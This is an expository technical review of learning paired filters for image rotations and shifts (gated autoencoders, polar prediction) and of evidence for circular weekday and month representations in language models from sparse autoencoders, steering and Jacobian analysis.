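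For example, suppose the prior favours no movement with a precision of 2, and the images suggest a turn of 90 degrees with a noise variance of 1. If both amplitudes are 4, the images add an arrow of length 16, and the most probable angle becomes 83 degrees with a precision of about 16, or a typical error of roughly 15 degrees. If both amplitudes are 0.5, the images add an arrow of length 0.25, and the most probable angle moves only to 7 degrees. Cohen and Welling present this as an advantage over Cadieu and Olshausen's model, which gives weak elements inaccurate phases that the user has to discard. Feedback from the second layer also steadies those phases, but it doesn't show how uncertain they are.

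In this version, every plane turns independently. A real rotation of the image by an angle $s$ turns all of them together, each by a whole multiple $\omega_k s$. With the planes coupled in this way and no prior preference, the probability of $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_k \kappa_k\cos(\omega_k s-\theta_k)\Big)$$

where $\kappa_k$ is the precision from plane $k$ alone and $\theta_k$ is its measured angle. If the image turned by 40 degrees, a plane with $\omega=3$ measures 120 degrees, which also fits turns of 160 and 280 degrees. A plane with $\omega=1$ picks out the right one. For an image that looks the same after a quarter turn, no plane can do this, and the distribution correctly has four equal peaks. A method that returns a single best angle would hide the other three.

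Cohen and Welling trained 100 filters on 250,000 pairs of noise patches related by random rotations, making the filters perpendicular again after every update. The learned filters were clean circular waves. They estimated each plane's multiple $\omega$ from patches rotated by 0.1 degrees, and got the correct value for all but a few planes. On 60,000 randomly rotated training digits and 10,000 test digits, nearest-neighbour matching that allowed for rotation was about as accurate as ordinary matching on upright digits.

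Matching images on amplitudes alone also worked well, but it lets each plane turn separately, so it treats two images as identical even if the relative phases between their planes differ. Combinations such as $\omega_j\theta_k-\omega_k\theta_j$, with the angles now measured from a fixed reference, keep the relative phases and don't change when the image rotates. Cohen and Welling found these combinations unstable in practice because the angles are inaccurate in planes with small amplitudes.

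### Predicting from the inferred transformation

With the reconstruction loss, the mapping units can carry some of the second image's content to the decoder instead of describing the change, because the encoder receives both images. Michalski and colleagues avoid this by inferring the mapping units from frames 1 and 2, applying them to frame 2, and comparing the result with frame 3. Content from frame 2 helps little here because the decoder already has that frame. In the classification test above, this predictive training raised accuracy from 76.4 to 79.4 per cent for shifts and from 97.6 to 98.2 per cent for rotations.

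Feeding each prediction back in as the next frame makes the network recurrent, so training can penalise errors several steps ahead. This assumes that the transformation stays the same. To handle changing speeds, Michalski, Memisevic and Konda's *Modeling Deep Temporal Dependencies with Recurrent “Grammar Cells”* (2014) adds a second gated autoencoder, whose two inputs are the mapping units for successive pairs of frames. If the phases in one plane are 0, 30 and 70 degrees in three successive frames, the first layer encodes advances of 30 and 40 degrees, and the second encodes the increase of 10. The network then predicts that the phase will advance by 50 degrees, to 120.

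The second layer can reuse the same mechanism because the outputs of several rotation detectors also lie in a plane. A detector with preferred angle $\theta_k$ outputs $\cos\theta_k\cos\Delta+\sin\theta_k\sin\Delta$ for an advance of $\Delta$, so changing $\Delta$ rotates the list of outputs around a circle in that plane. The squeezing function $s$ distorts the circle somewhat.

In a second classification test, again with eight classes, the movements accelerated and the classifier had to identify the acceleration. The table gives the accuracy in percent after predictive training.

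| Input to the classifier | Accelerating rotations | Accelerating shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping units for frames 1 and 2 | 18.1 | 20.9 |
| Mapping units for frames 2 and 3 | 29.3 | 34.4 |
| Both sets together | 74.0 | 42.7 |
| Second layer | 74.4 | 80.6 |

The second layer nearly doubled the accuracy for shifts but made almost no difference for rotations. The rotations were small, with initial speeds of at most 15 degrees per frame, so a linear classifier may be able to compare the two sets of mapping units without their products. Before predictive training, the second layer reached only 53.7 and 63.4 per cent accuracy. Predictive training failed unless each layer had first learned to reconstruct its inputs.

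The network also predicted chirps, waves whose frequency rises or falls over time. Given the first 50 values of a sequence, it had to produce the remaining 110. Its mean squared error was 0.323, compared with 1.159 for a standard recurrent network and 1.624 for a conditional Boltzmann machine. The data had a variance of about 1, so always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1. The gated network's error was well below that, which shows that it captured the signal. Both alternatives did worse than predicting the average, so beating them is little evidence of how the gated network would compare with a well-tuned model.

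Results on films of toy objects seen from changing viewpoints are less clear. Michalski and colleagues write that only the two-layer model could extrapolate the change of viewpoint, but they report a larger error for it (582.1) than for the one-layer model (448.4). Either the two numbers are in the wrong order or the two-layer model's predictions looked better despite having a larger pixel error.

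### Limits of the method

Shifts and rotations don't commute. Moving a picture to the right and then rotating it by 90 degrees about the centre of the frame puts it in a different place than rotating it first. So no single set of planes works for both families, and a network trained on a mixture has to divide its filters between them. Memisevic observed this in a network trained on both kinds of dot images. Neither set of planes can exactly describe a movement that combines a shift and a rotation.

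Real transformations also break the assumption of orthogonality. When a 13-pixel patch shifts by 3 pixels, almost a quarter of its content is new. Memisevic notes that experiments suggest some robustness to such departures, but that nobody had measured it. Cohen and Welling's version also requires perpendicular filters, so it can learn at most half as many planes as there are dimensions. It therefore can't learn an overcomplete dictionary, which superposition in a language model would require.

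Gated autoencoders don't produce sparse amplitudes by default either. The mapping units describe a pair of images, and the model needs one image to reconstruct the other. The loss doesn't limit how many planes are active, and the products mix the two images' amplitudes, so amplitudes of 4 and 4 give the same product as 2 and 8. The learned filters can be used to compute an amplitude for a single image, but training doesn't make it a compact description of that image.

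The need for paired inputs matters most for language models. Michalski and colleagues suggested applying their network to words, because language contains sequences and analogies. To look for a weekday feature, one could pair activations from sentences that differ only in the day, matching each day with the next. Steps through the week commute, and the theory allows for up to three planes. A one-day step would rotate activations in these planes by about 51, 103 and 154 degrees, respectively.

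However, the network could find these planes even if the model had no weekday circle. Suppose the model stores the seven days as seven perpendicular vectors of equal length. The transformation that takes each day's vector to the next day's is orthogonal, and it turns three planes by exactly these angles. The same would be true if the days were shuffled, so the rotation in this case comes from the pairs that the researcher chose. Seven perpendicular vectors have equal amplitudes in all three planes, whereas a single circle in calendar order has amplitude only in the 51-degree plane. Researchers would need to measure these amplitudes before treating a gated autoencoder's result as evidence for a two-dimensional feature.

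### Recent models of form and motion

Yun's 2025 model also uses multiplication, but it adds an explicit description of the content. It multiplies form variables by motion variables. The form variables can represent the content that a gated autoencoder leaves in the input image, and together they stay the same for an object that persists over time. Yun reports that separating form from motion allows compact representations and prediction of video, but the conference abstract gives no error figures or comparison with gated autoencoders.

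The related model by Chuang and colleagues does not require pairs of images, but its recurrent inference takes many steps, while a gated autoencoder computes its mapping units in one step.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis* (2024) makes the transformations themselves sparse. A deep network converts each frame into latent variables, and a small set of learned flow fields moves these variables from one frame to the next. Each flow has a switch that is usually off and a separate value for its speed. The model learned to assign different transformations to different flows, and a user can combine flows or switch between them partway through a sequence. Because the deep network can first map the data into a more convenient form, the transformation need not be a rotation in pixel space. But a flow then no longer corresponds to a fixed pair of patterns, so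 this approach loses the simple link between one feature and one plane that makes complex elements attractive for interpreting activations.

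## Learning pairs by predicting the next frame

Michalski and colleagues added prediction to a network that had first learned to reconstruct its inputs. In *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations*, Fiquet and Simoncelli (2023) train on prediction alone and give each pair of filters an explicit amplitude and phase. To predict the next frame, their polar predictor advances each phase by the amount it changed between the last two frames.

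### From two frames to a third

The model predicts a frame and learns from the error in five steps:

1. It multiplies each of the last two frames by both parts of every complex element and sums the products. This gives each element a complex coefficient $z_{t-1}$ for the earlier frame and $z_t$ for the current one.
2. It measures the phase advance from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$.
3. It keeps the current amplitude and adds the same advance to the current phase.
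4. It adds up the elements, weighted by these predicted coefficients, to form the next frame.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the elements to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the actual frame.

If an element's phase goes from 20 to 50 degrees from one frame to the next, the model predicts 80 degrees for the frame after that. If its amplitude goes from 3 to 4, the model predicts that it will stay at 4.

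The model does not search for coefficients, and it has no penalty favouring sparse or slow amplitudes. It learns to pair filters from movement. If the two parts of an element were identical, its phase could only be 45 or 225 degrees. The model could then only repeat the pattern or invert it, so it would mispredict stripes that drift by a quarter of a period. A quadrature pair predicts them correctly. If nothing in the film moves, every phase advance is zero, and any set of filters that can rebuild the frame predicts the next one perfectly, however the filters are paired. The sparse objective, in contrast, can form pairs from still images.

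### Multiplying instead of subtracting angles

The model never computes an angle. It obtains the predicted coefficient as

$$\hat z_{t+1}=\delta_t z_t,\qquad \delta_t=\frac{z_t\,z_{t-1}^*}{|z_t|\,|z_{t-1}|}$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. Multiplying complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles, and the conjugate reverses an angle. In the example, $z_t z_{t-1}^*$ has length 4 × 3 = 12 and angle 50° − 20° = 30°. Dividing by 12 leaves a number of length 1 at 30 degrees, which turns $z_t$ to 80 degrees without changing its length.

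Angles a full turn apart are the same point in the complex plane, so the product also removes the need to unwrap angles, a step that noise can disrupt. The product varies smoothly with the filters, except where a coefficient is zero, so gradient descent can be used to train them.

Movements beyond half a wavelength cause less trouble for prediction than for speed estimation. An advance of 225 degrees looks the same as one of −135 degrees, but repeating either one leads to the same next phase. However, *Visual Temporal Prediction* (Fiquet, 2024) shows that a phase shift approximates a movement only when the movement is small compared with the inverse of the filter's bandwidth, which is roughly the width of the filter's window.

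Dividing by the amplitudes makes a phase measured at low amplitude count as much as a reliable one, a drawback Memisevic pointed out for gated autoencoders. If an edge has just entered the window, $z_{t-1}$ may be mostly noise while $z_t$ is large, so the model adds a strong pattern in the wrong position. Extrapolation magnifies noise even at steady amplitudes, because the predicted phase is twice the current phase minus the previous one. Independent errors of 11 degrees in the two measured phases become a typical error of about 25 degrees in the prediction.

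Fiquet also writes the prediction as a sum of past coefficients. With equal amplitudes and a phase advance of $\Delta$, it is

$$\hat z_{t+1}=2\cos\Delta\;z_t-z_{t-1}$$

Ordinary linear extrapolation has the same form, with 2 in place of $2\cos\Delta$. Because the weight depends on the frames, Fiquet compares the model to self-attention, which many language models use to combine information from earlier tokens. The analogy is loose, since attention weights are never negative and a single attention head could not subtract the earlier coefficient in this way. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic learn circular features, and Fiquet asks whether larger models rely on them too.

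### The Fourier shift theorem

For a pattern that moves without changing shape, the Fourier shift theorem explains why repeating a phase advance works. Take a row of $N$ pixels $x_n$ in which content that leaves one end re-enters at the other. Its Fourier coefficients are

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

Moving the pattern by $v$ pixels replaces $x_n$ with $x_{n-v}$. Substituting $m=n-v$ in the sum takes a constant factor outside it, and the new coefficient is

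$$X'_k=e^{-j2\pi kv/N}X_k$$

Every amplitude therefore stays the same, and every phase changes by an amount proportional to its frequency $k$. At constant speed, each phase changes by a fixed amount from one frame to the next.

A single bright pixel in a dark row moves from position 1 to position 2, and will be at position 3 in the next frame. Linear extrapolation of the brightness values predicts 2 at position 2, −1 at position 1 and 0 at position 3, which gives a squared error of 6. Copying the last frame gives an error of 2. Repeating the phase advance of every Fourier coefficient predicts the next row exactly.

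### Why two dimensions, and when more

Fiquet and Simoncelli extend this argument from shifts to groups. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations of a picture about its centre. It is compact if, roughly, its range is limited, as with angles but not with unlimited enlargement. It is commutative if the order of two transformations never matters.

When a compact group acts linearly on data, the data space splits into blocks that the group never mixes and that cannot be split further, by the Peter-Weyl theorem. If the group is also commutative, each block is a single complex number, and a transformation only changes its phase. In real numbers, each block is a pair of coefficients, or a single coefficient if the group only leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign. Gated autoencoders find the planes defined by these pairs for shifts and rotations.

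Steps through the week form a commutative group with seven members. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) expands a feature with a value for each member of any such cycle of odd length $n$ into a constant plus $(n-1)/2$ sinusoids, each with its own amplitude and phase. The days of the week need a constant and three sinusoids, each of which takes a pair of directions. The twelve months need a constant, five pairs and one pattern that changes sign every month, which takes only a single direction. The theory therefore gives the size of these blocks of directions, but a language model could use one of the pairs, several or none.

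Some transformations need larger blocks. Each rotation of three-dimensional space turns one plane, but rotations about different axes turn different planes, so no plane maps to itself under all of them. The three coordinates of a point therefore form a block that can't be split, and a single complex element can't represent it.

Two-dimensional blocks don't guarantee that phase advances steadily, either. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) explains that rotations and reflections of a flat picture don't commute, yet none of their blocks has more than two dimensions. A reflection can turn a phase of 20 degrees into −20. A second reflection restores it to 20, but the polar predictor would repeat the change of −40 degrees and predict −60.

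### Tests on known transformations

Fiquet and Simoncelli checked whether training finds the expected pairs. They took 100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, moved or rotated each one to make a sequence of 11 frames, and trained 32 pairs of filters.

- On shifts with wrap-around, the filters became striped waves across the whole patch, with a quarter cycle between the two members of each pair.
- On rotations, they became waves that run around the centre.
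- On a window sliding over a larger picture, where new content enters at the border, many became localised waves, but some had no clear structure.
- On a mixture of shifts and rotations, some filters suited one and some the other. The model can't switch to a different set of filters for each sequence, so it had to compromise.

Some of the finest waves were missing in all four cases, because photographs have little power at high frequencies and leaving those waves out adds little error. The evidence is pictures of the filters, with no numerical score for how many pairs match the theory. The design also fixes the group size at two, so these results show that training can find the right planes, but not whether it would form pairs without that constraint.

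### Predicting natural films

For natural films, the model applies its filters at every position and at several image scales. Fiquet and Simoncelli compared it with six alternatives on two collections: DAVIS, which has 60 films for training and 30 for testing, and van Hateren's wildlife footage. One alternative, motion compensation, is the standard approach in video compression. It estimates how each 8 by 8 pixel block has just moved and repeats that movement. The fixed-filter method repeats phase advances in a steerable pyramid, which involves no learning. The convolutional network and the U-net are conventional deep networks with 20 nonlinear layers, and the U-net processes the image at several resolutions.

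The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error.

| Method | DAVIS, training | DAVIS, test | Van Hateren, training | Van Hateren, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last frame | 21.32 | 20.02 | 27.10 | 26.41 |
| Motion compensation | 23.83 | 22.37 | 28.56 | 27.93 |
| Phase advance, fixed filters | 25.13 | 23.82 | 29.50 | 28.83 |
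| Polar predictor | 25.31 | 24.11 | 30.16 | 29.11 |
| Quadratic predictor | 25.38 | 24.04 | 30.28 | 29.07 |
| Convolutional network | 25.78 | 23.58 | 31.16 | 29.09 |
| U-net | 26.91 | 23.94 | 31.52 | 29.26 |

On the DAVIS test movies, the polar predictor's squared error is about 33 per cent lower than motion compensation's. Most of this advantage comes from using phase rather than from learning the filters. With fixed filters, the method achieves 3.80 of the 4.09 decibels that the polar predictor gains over copying the previous frame, and learning the filters lowers the error by only about another 6 per cent. The learned filters form quadrature pairs that cover a range of orientations and frequencies, so predicting natural movies produces much the same elements as sparse reconstruction.

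The comparison with deep networks is closer. The polar predictor's test error is about 4 per cent lower than the U-net's on DAVIS and about 4 per cent higher on van Hateren's films. Fiquet and Simoncelli attribute the DAVIS result to overfitting by the U-net. The training scores support this, since the U-net does far better than the polar predictor on the films used for training. Fiquet's thesis adds that the polar predictor has the advantage when training data are scarce, so more data could reverse the DAVIS result. Both deep networks also follow designs from 2015 and 2016. The test films had some influence on training, because the program lowered the learning rate whenever the test error stopped improving.

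Fiquet and Simoncelli write that the polar predictor has roughly 30 times fewer parameters than the convolutional network, but the counts they list, 7,744 and 666,496, differ by a factor of 86. The polar predictor was still slower than the U-net, taking 9.7 milliseconds to process an 11-frame clip, compared with 2.7 for the U-net.

### Groups larger than two

The quadratic predictor divides the filter outputs into groups of any size $g$, rather than only pairs, and scales each group to length 1 in both frames. It then forms weighted sums of the scaled outputs, squares them, and uses a second set of weights to combine the squares into a $g\times g$ matrix. Multiplying the group's current outputs by this matrix gives its predicted outputs for the next frame. Training learns both sets of weights together with the filters.

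The phase advance is a special case. For a pair, the matrix should be the rotation

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\Delta&-\sin\Delta\\ \sin\Delta&\cos\Delta\end{pmatrix}$$

and its entries are sums of products of scaled outputs from the two frames. Squares can supply these products, since $\alpha\beta=\frac14\left[(\alpha+\beta)^2-(\alpha-\beta)^2\right]$. Six squared units are enough for a pair. They resemble the units of the motion-energy model, and Fiquet and Simoncelli developed this version mainly to relate prediction to neurons in the visual cortex.

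The quadratic predictor, with groups of four filters and 12 squared units, fitted the training films slightly better than the polar predictor but the test films slightly worse. Larger groups therefore didn't help predict the next frame in these films. This result mildly supports describing local motion with pairs, but it doesn't apply to features unrelated to motion.

### What the model assumes

The polar predictor assumes an element's amplitude stays constant. If an edge entering the window has raised the amplitude from 1 to 2, the model predicts 2 for the next frame, even if the true value is 3. It also assumes the phase changes at a constant rate. After phases of 0, 30 and 70 degrees it predicts 110, while the two-layer network of Michalski and colleagues would continue the acceleration and predict 120.

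Finally, the model predicts each element's future independently, so, unlike the second layer of Cadieu and Olshausen's model, it can't use neighbouring elements on the same object to correct a noisy phase advance. Fiquet and Simoncelli acknowledge that their filters don't separate the dynamics of natural films into fully independent parts.

Squared error also causes a problem when the future is uncertain. If an edge may pass either behind an object or in front of it, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a blurred average of the two outcomes. Fiquet replaces the single prediction with a network that samples possible next frames. This handles such cases but loses the simple link between an element and its phase.

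Fiquet and Simoncelli also criticise sparse coding because a code that selects a few elements can switch abruptly between them even when the image changes smoothly. Cadieu and Olshausen's smoothness penalty makes such switches less likely but doesn't prevent them. Without sparsity, though, every filter responds to everything that overlaps with it. That is tolerable for predicting pixels but a serious weakness in a language model if superposition holds, because each coefficient would mix the intended feature with many others.

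### Later work and the choice of objective

Some related methods also aim to make films easy to extrapolate, but don't use pairs. *Learning predictive neural representations by straightening natural videos* (Niu, Savin and Simoncelli, 2023) trains a deep network so that its outputs follow straight paths over time. The objective needs an extra term to prevent trivial solutions, such as giving every frame the same output. The polar predictor avoids that problem because it has to produce the pixels of the next frame.

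Favoring straightness can also make predictions less accurate. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026), adding a straightness term to PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of driving films, raised its squared error from 0.00687 to 0.00976, still less than half the error of copying the last frame. The form-and-motion model by Yun and colleagues is closer to complex-valued coding, but their abstract doesn't compare it with polar prediction.

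In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical video encoders, one to reconstruct pixels and the other to predict learned features, to isolate the effect of the objective. The reconstructing encoder preserved more information about the physical state and was slightly better at predicting one step ahead, but the predictive encoder accumulated less error over many steps. Neither encoder used phases, and the predictive one, unlike the polar predictor, didn't predict pixels, so these results are only a rough guide to the methods below.

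For language-model activations, the kind of data a method needs matters more than its accuracy on movies. Activations from ordinary text don't rotate steadily from one token to the next, so polar prediction won't work on them unless a researcher constructs sequences that do. Sparse reconstruction can learn from unordered examples, and it is the only one of the three methods designed to explain each activation with a few elements.

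| | Sparse reconstruction with slow amplitudes | Gated autoencoder | Polar prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | successive frames, or unordered examples without the smoothness term | pairs of inputs related by a transformation | at least three successive frames with steady change |
| What forces the pairing | a shared amplitude that is sparse and slow | nothing by default; the user can fix which filters are pooled | repeating the phase advance must predict the next frame |
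| How phase is obtained | iterative search for each frame | only phase differences, from products of filter outputs | directly from two filter outputs |
| Sparse code | yes | no | no |
| Typical failure | erratic phase at low amplitude | filters for one plane spread over several factors | blur or misplaced patterns where objects appear, vanish or change speed |

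## Measuring weekday and month circles in language models

Ordinary text has no steady rotation to learn from, so evidence for a weekday circle has to come from how the activations for different days are arranged and from what a model does when researchers edit them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of evidence in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In later studies, researchers confirmed the arrangement but disagreed about what it means.

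### Defining a two-dimensional feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some part of the input space. Suppose the vectors lie in a plane. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes gives two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- They are separable, meaning statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$.
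- They form a mixture, meaning that the distribution is the sum of two parts that don't overlap, one of which lies on a line.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The latitude and longitude of place names might be separable. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and no two were active together. A circular distribution that is sparser than a Gaussian, like the one for quadrature pairs of image filters, is not separable under any rotation and shift.

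Real activations seldom meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates at any rotation,

$$S=\min_{\theta} I(a;b)$$

where mutual information measures, in bits, how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The program tries 1,000 angles. A low score means that the feature is nearly separable.

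The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits into a thin band around a line:

$$M_\epsilon=\max_{v,\,c}\;P\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E\left[(v\cdot f+c)^2\right]}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's vector, and $v$ and $c$ set the direction and position of the line. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the band extends on either side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. A high score means that much of the data is nearly one-dimensional. In a test on artificial data, a feature with 64 per cent of its points inside the band was classed as a likely mixture, and one with 18 per cent as an unlikely one.

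### Seven separate points can pass

Neither index measures whether a feature is continuous. Seven equally frequent points, evenly spaced on a circle, score 29 per cent, because a straight line meets a circle at most twice and the band around the line is too narrow at $\epsilon=0.1$ to hold a third point. A continuous circle scores about 22 per cent, only 7 percentage points less, because the band can cover a short arc near the edge.

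The seven points are also not separable. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two days possible, and the mutual information between the coordinates never falls below 1.95 bits. Engels and colleagues treated values under 0.5 bits as a sign of separability in their artificial data.

The exact definition is stricter than the index because it sets no minimum share for the part on the line, so even two isolated points on a line would make the feature a mixture. Engels and colleagues use the index, however, and state that it doesn't require continuity. A high rank on both scores is evidence that the days share a plane, but it doesn't establish whether the plane contains a continuous variable or seven discrete states.

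### Finding circles among sparse autoencoder latents

Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder can reveal a two-dimensional feature even though each latent has only one direction. If only two latents covered the feature's plane, both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should therefore produce many latents in the same plane, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring latents would have similar directions, so grouping latents by similarity should recover the plane.

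The search has three steps:

1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For each group, rebuild the activations using only that group's latents, leaving out inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Project the rebuilt activations onto pairs of principal components, and inspect the result by eye or with the two indices.

The method recovered both circles almost exactly on artificial data made of two circles in perpendicular planes. Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly half of them. Three groups showed items in circular order: one for weekdays, one for months, and one for years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, respectively, by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index.

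The ranking narrowed the search, but people picked out the circles and chose the components that showed them best, usually the second and third. The first component measured intensity, which appeared as the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The intensity resembles an amplitude that varies while the phase stays the same.

The calendar order is harder to explain by selection. Ignoring starting point and direction, there are 360 ways to order the seven weekdays around a circle and almost 20 million ways to order the twelve months.

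Engels and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents each. They grouped the layer 8 latents into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000 of them. They found weekdays and months again, but no other clearly irreducible feature. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

The Mistral circles also contained other words. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. Some positions between the named days and months therefore hold words with related meanings rather than intermediate times.

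### Changing the day by changing the angle

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer calendar questions such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 questions for weekdays and 144 for months.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
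| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic. The other two models do well on the calendar questions but fail on the same sums written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

In the main experiment, Engels and colleagues edited the activation of the day named in the question. They reduced the activations to their five leading principal components and fitted a linear probe from these components to the point $(\cos 2\pi d/7,\ \sin 2\pi d/7)$, where $d$ is the day number. To replace Monday with Thursday, they wrote Thursday's point into the probe's plane and set the rest of the activation to its average over all questions, so that the angle was the only information about the day left in that activation. They then measured the effect on the model's logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens.

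In early layers, setting the two coordinates on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday, and it usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question. The circle therefore contains enough information for the model to identify the day. However, each edit used one of the seven known points, so the experiment could not test the parts of the circle between them.

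A second version, in Mistral 7B, used the plane from the autoencoder instead of a plane fitted to the questions. At layer 8, the fitted probe raised the new answer's logit above the old one's by 2.58 on average (odds of about 13 to 1), and the autoencoder's plane raised it by 2.01 (about 7 to 1). The autoencoder's plane, which was found without any knowledge of the task, transferred better between layers. When Engels and colleagues applied the layer-8 probes at layer 6, it still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted probe had almost no effect.

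They also wrote points at many radii and angles into layer 5 of Mistral. The highest-scoring day depended mainly on the angle, as it should if phase encodes the day. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, so the plane would have divided into sectors even if the variable were continuous.

### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues looked for values between weekdays by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the activation for the early phrase was closer to Sunday, and the activation for the late phrase was closer to Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

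Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence from steering in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer. A smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order formed a weekday ring.

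They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the seven days and to all other tokens. They compared two such distributions, $p$ and $q$, by their Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\right\|$$

which is an ordinary straight-line distance once every probability has been replaced by its square root. The outputs formed a ring too, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to days next to the right answer.

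Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the ring or in a straight line. Along the ring, probability passed through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The table compares the paths for weekdays and months.

| Measure | Weekdays, ring | Weekdays, straight line | Months, ring | Months, straight line |
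|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between distances in activations and distances along the output curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Departure of steered outputs from the output curve (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Match with the activation path found by working backwards from the outputs ($R^2$) | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

In the last row, an optimiser searched for activations that would move the output along its own curve. The path it found was closer to the ring than to the straight line, so the geometries of the activations and outputs agree in both directions.

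These results favour the ring as a steering path, but they are weaker evidence for continuity. Both curves are interpolated through averages, so an output halfway between Monday and Tuesday counts as natural because it lies near the interpolated curve, even though the model may never produce it on its own. The experiment also took place four layers before the end of a 32-layer model, on questions whose answers are weekdays. At that depth, the activation already encodes the coming answer, so changing it gradually can change the output probabilities gradually with little further computation.

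### Seven regions of low sensitivity

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested continuity by steering at a much earlier layer. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and built the ring from activations at the weekday token in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved the weekday token's activation around the ring at constant speed and observed the activation at the end of the sentence in layer 28.

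The response changed little when the steered activation was near a day and quickly when it was between days. This contrast grew over successive layers, so it developed inside the network and was not just an effect of the final conversion to probabilities.

Earlier work had found that naturally occurring activations tend to sit in regions where small changes have little effect downstream, with sharp boundaries between the regions. Gupta and colleagues used this to test which parts of the ring behave like naturally occurring activations. They computed the Jacobian at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. This matrix contains the rates at which the later activation changes with each entry of the earlier one, and its overall magnitude measures the combined sensitivity to changes in all directions.

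Sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each day, that extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The next table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction outside the ring's space | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
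| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only for movement along the ring. Across all directions combined, it is 12 per cent in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. The first column shows that the responses of the two larger models stay steady near each day and change rapidly between days. The evidence that the arcs are abnormal places for an activation in general is weaker.

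Gupta and colleagues tested whether the steps arise because the vocabulary has seven day names and no words for the points between them. This is unlikely in their sentences, where the day names together had only a 2 per cent chance of coming next, compared with 74 per cent in the arithmetic questions. Removing all weekday tokens from the output made the signal considerably smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens followed the same sevenfold pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than the vectors of random tokens were.

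They also repeated the test on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the named day at layer 2 again produced steps, with a ratio of 3.56 along the ring. Steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two studies therefore agree on what happens in each place but differ on which place shows how the model represents a day. The early test is the better guide because it leaves 26 layers that could use an intermediate value, and those layers mostly suppress it.

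### Time of day lies mostly outside the ring

If the arc from Monday to Tuesday represented the passing of Monday, clock times should spread along it. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days. The main direction of variation between hours was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane.

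The remainder showed the pattern that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours shifted towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as the hours did.

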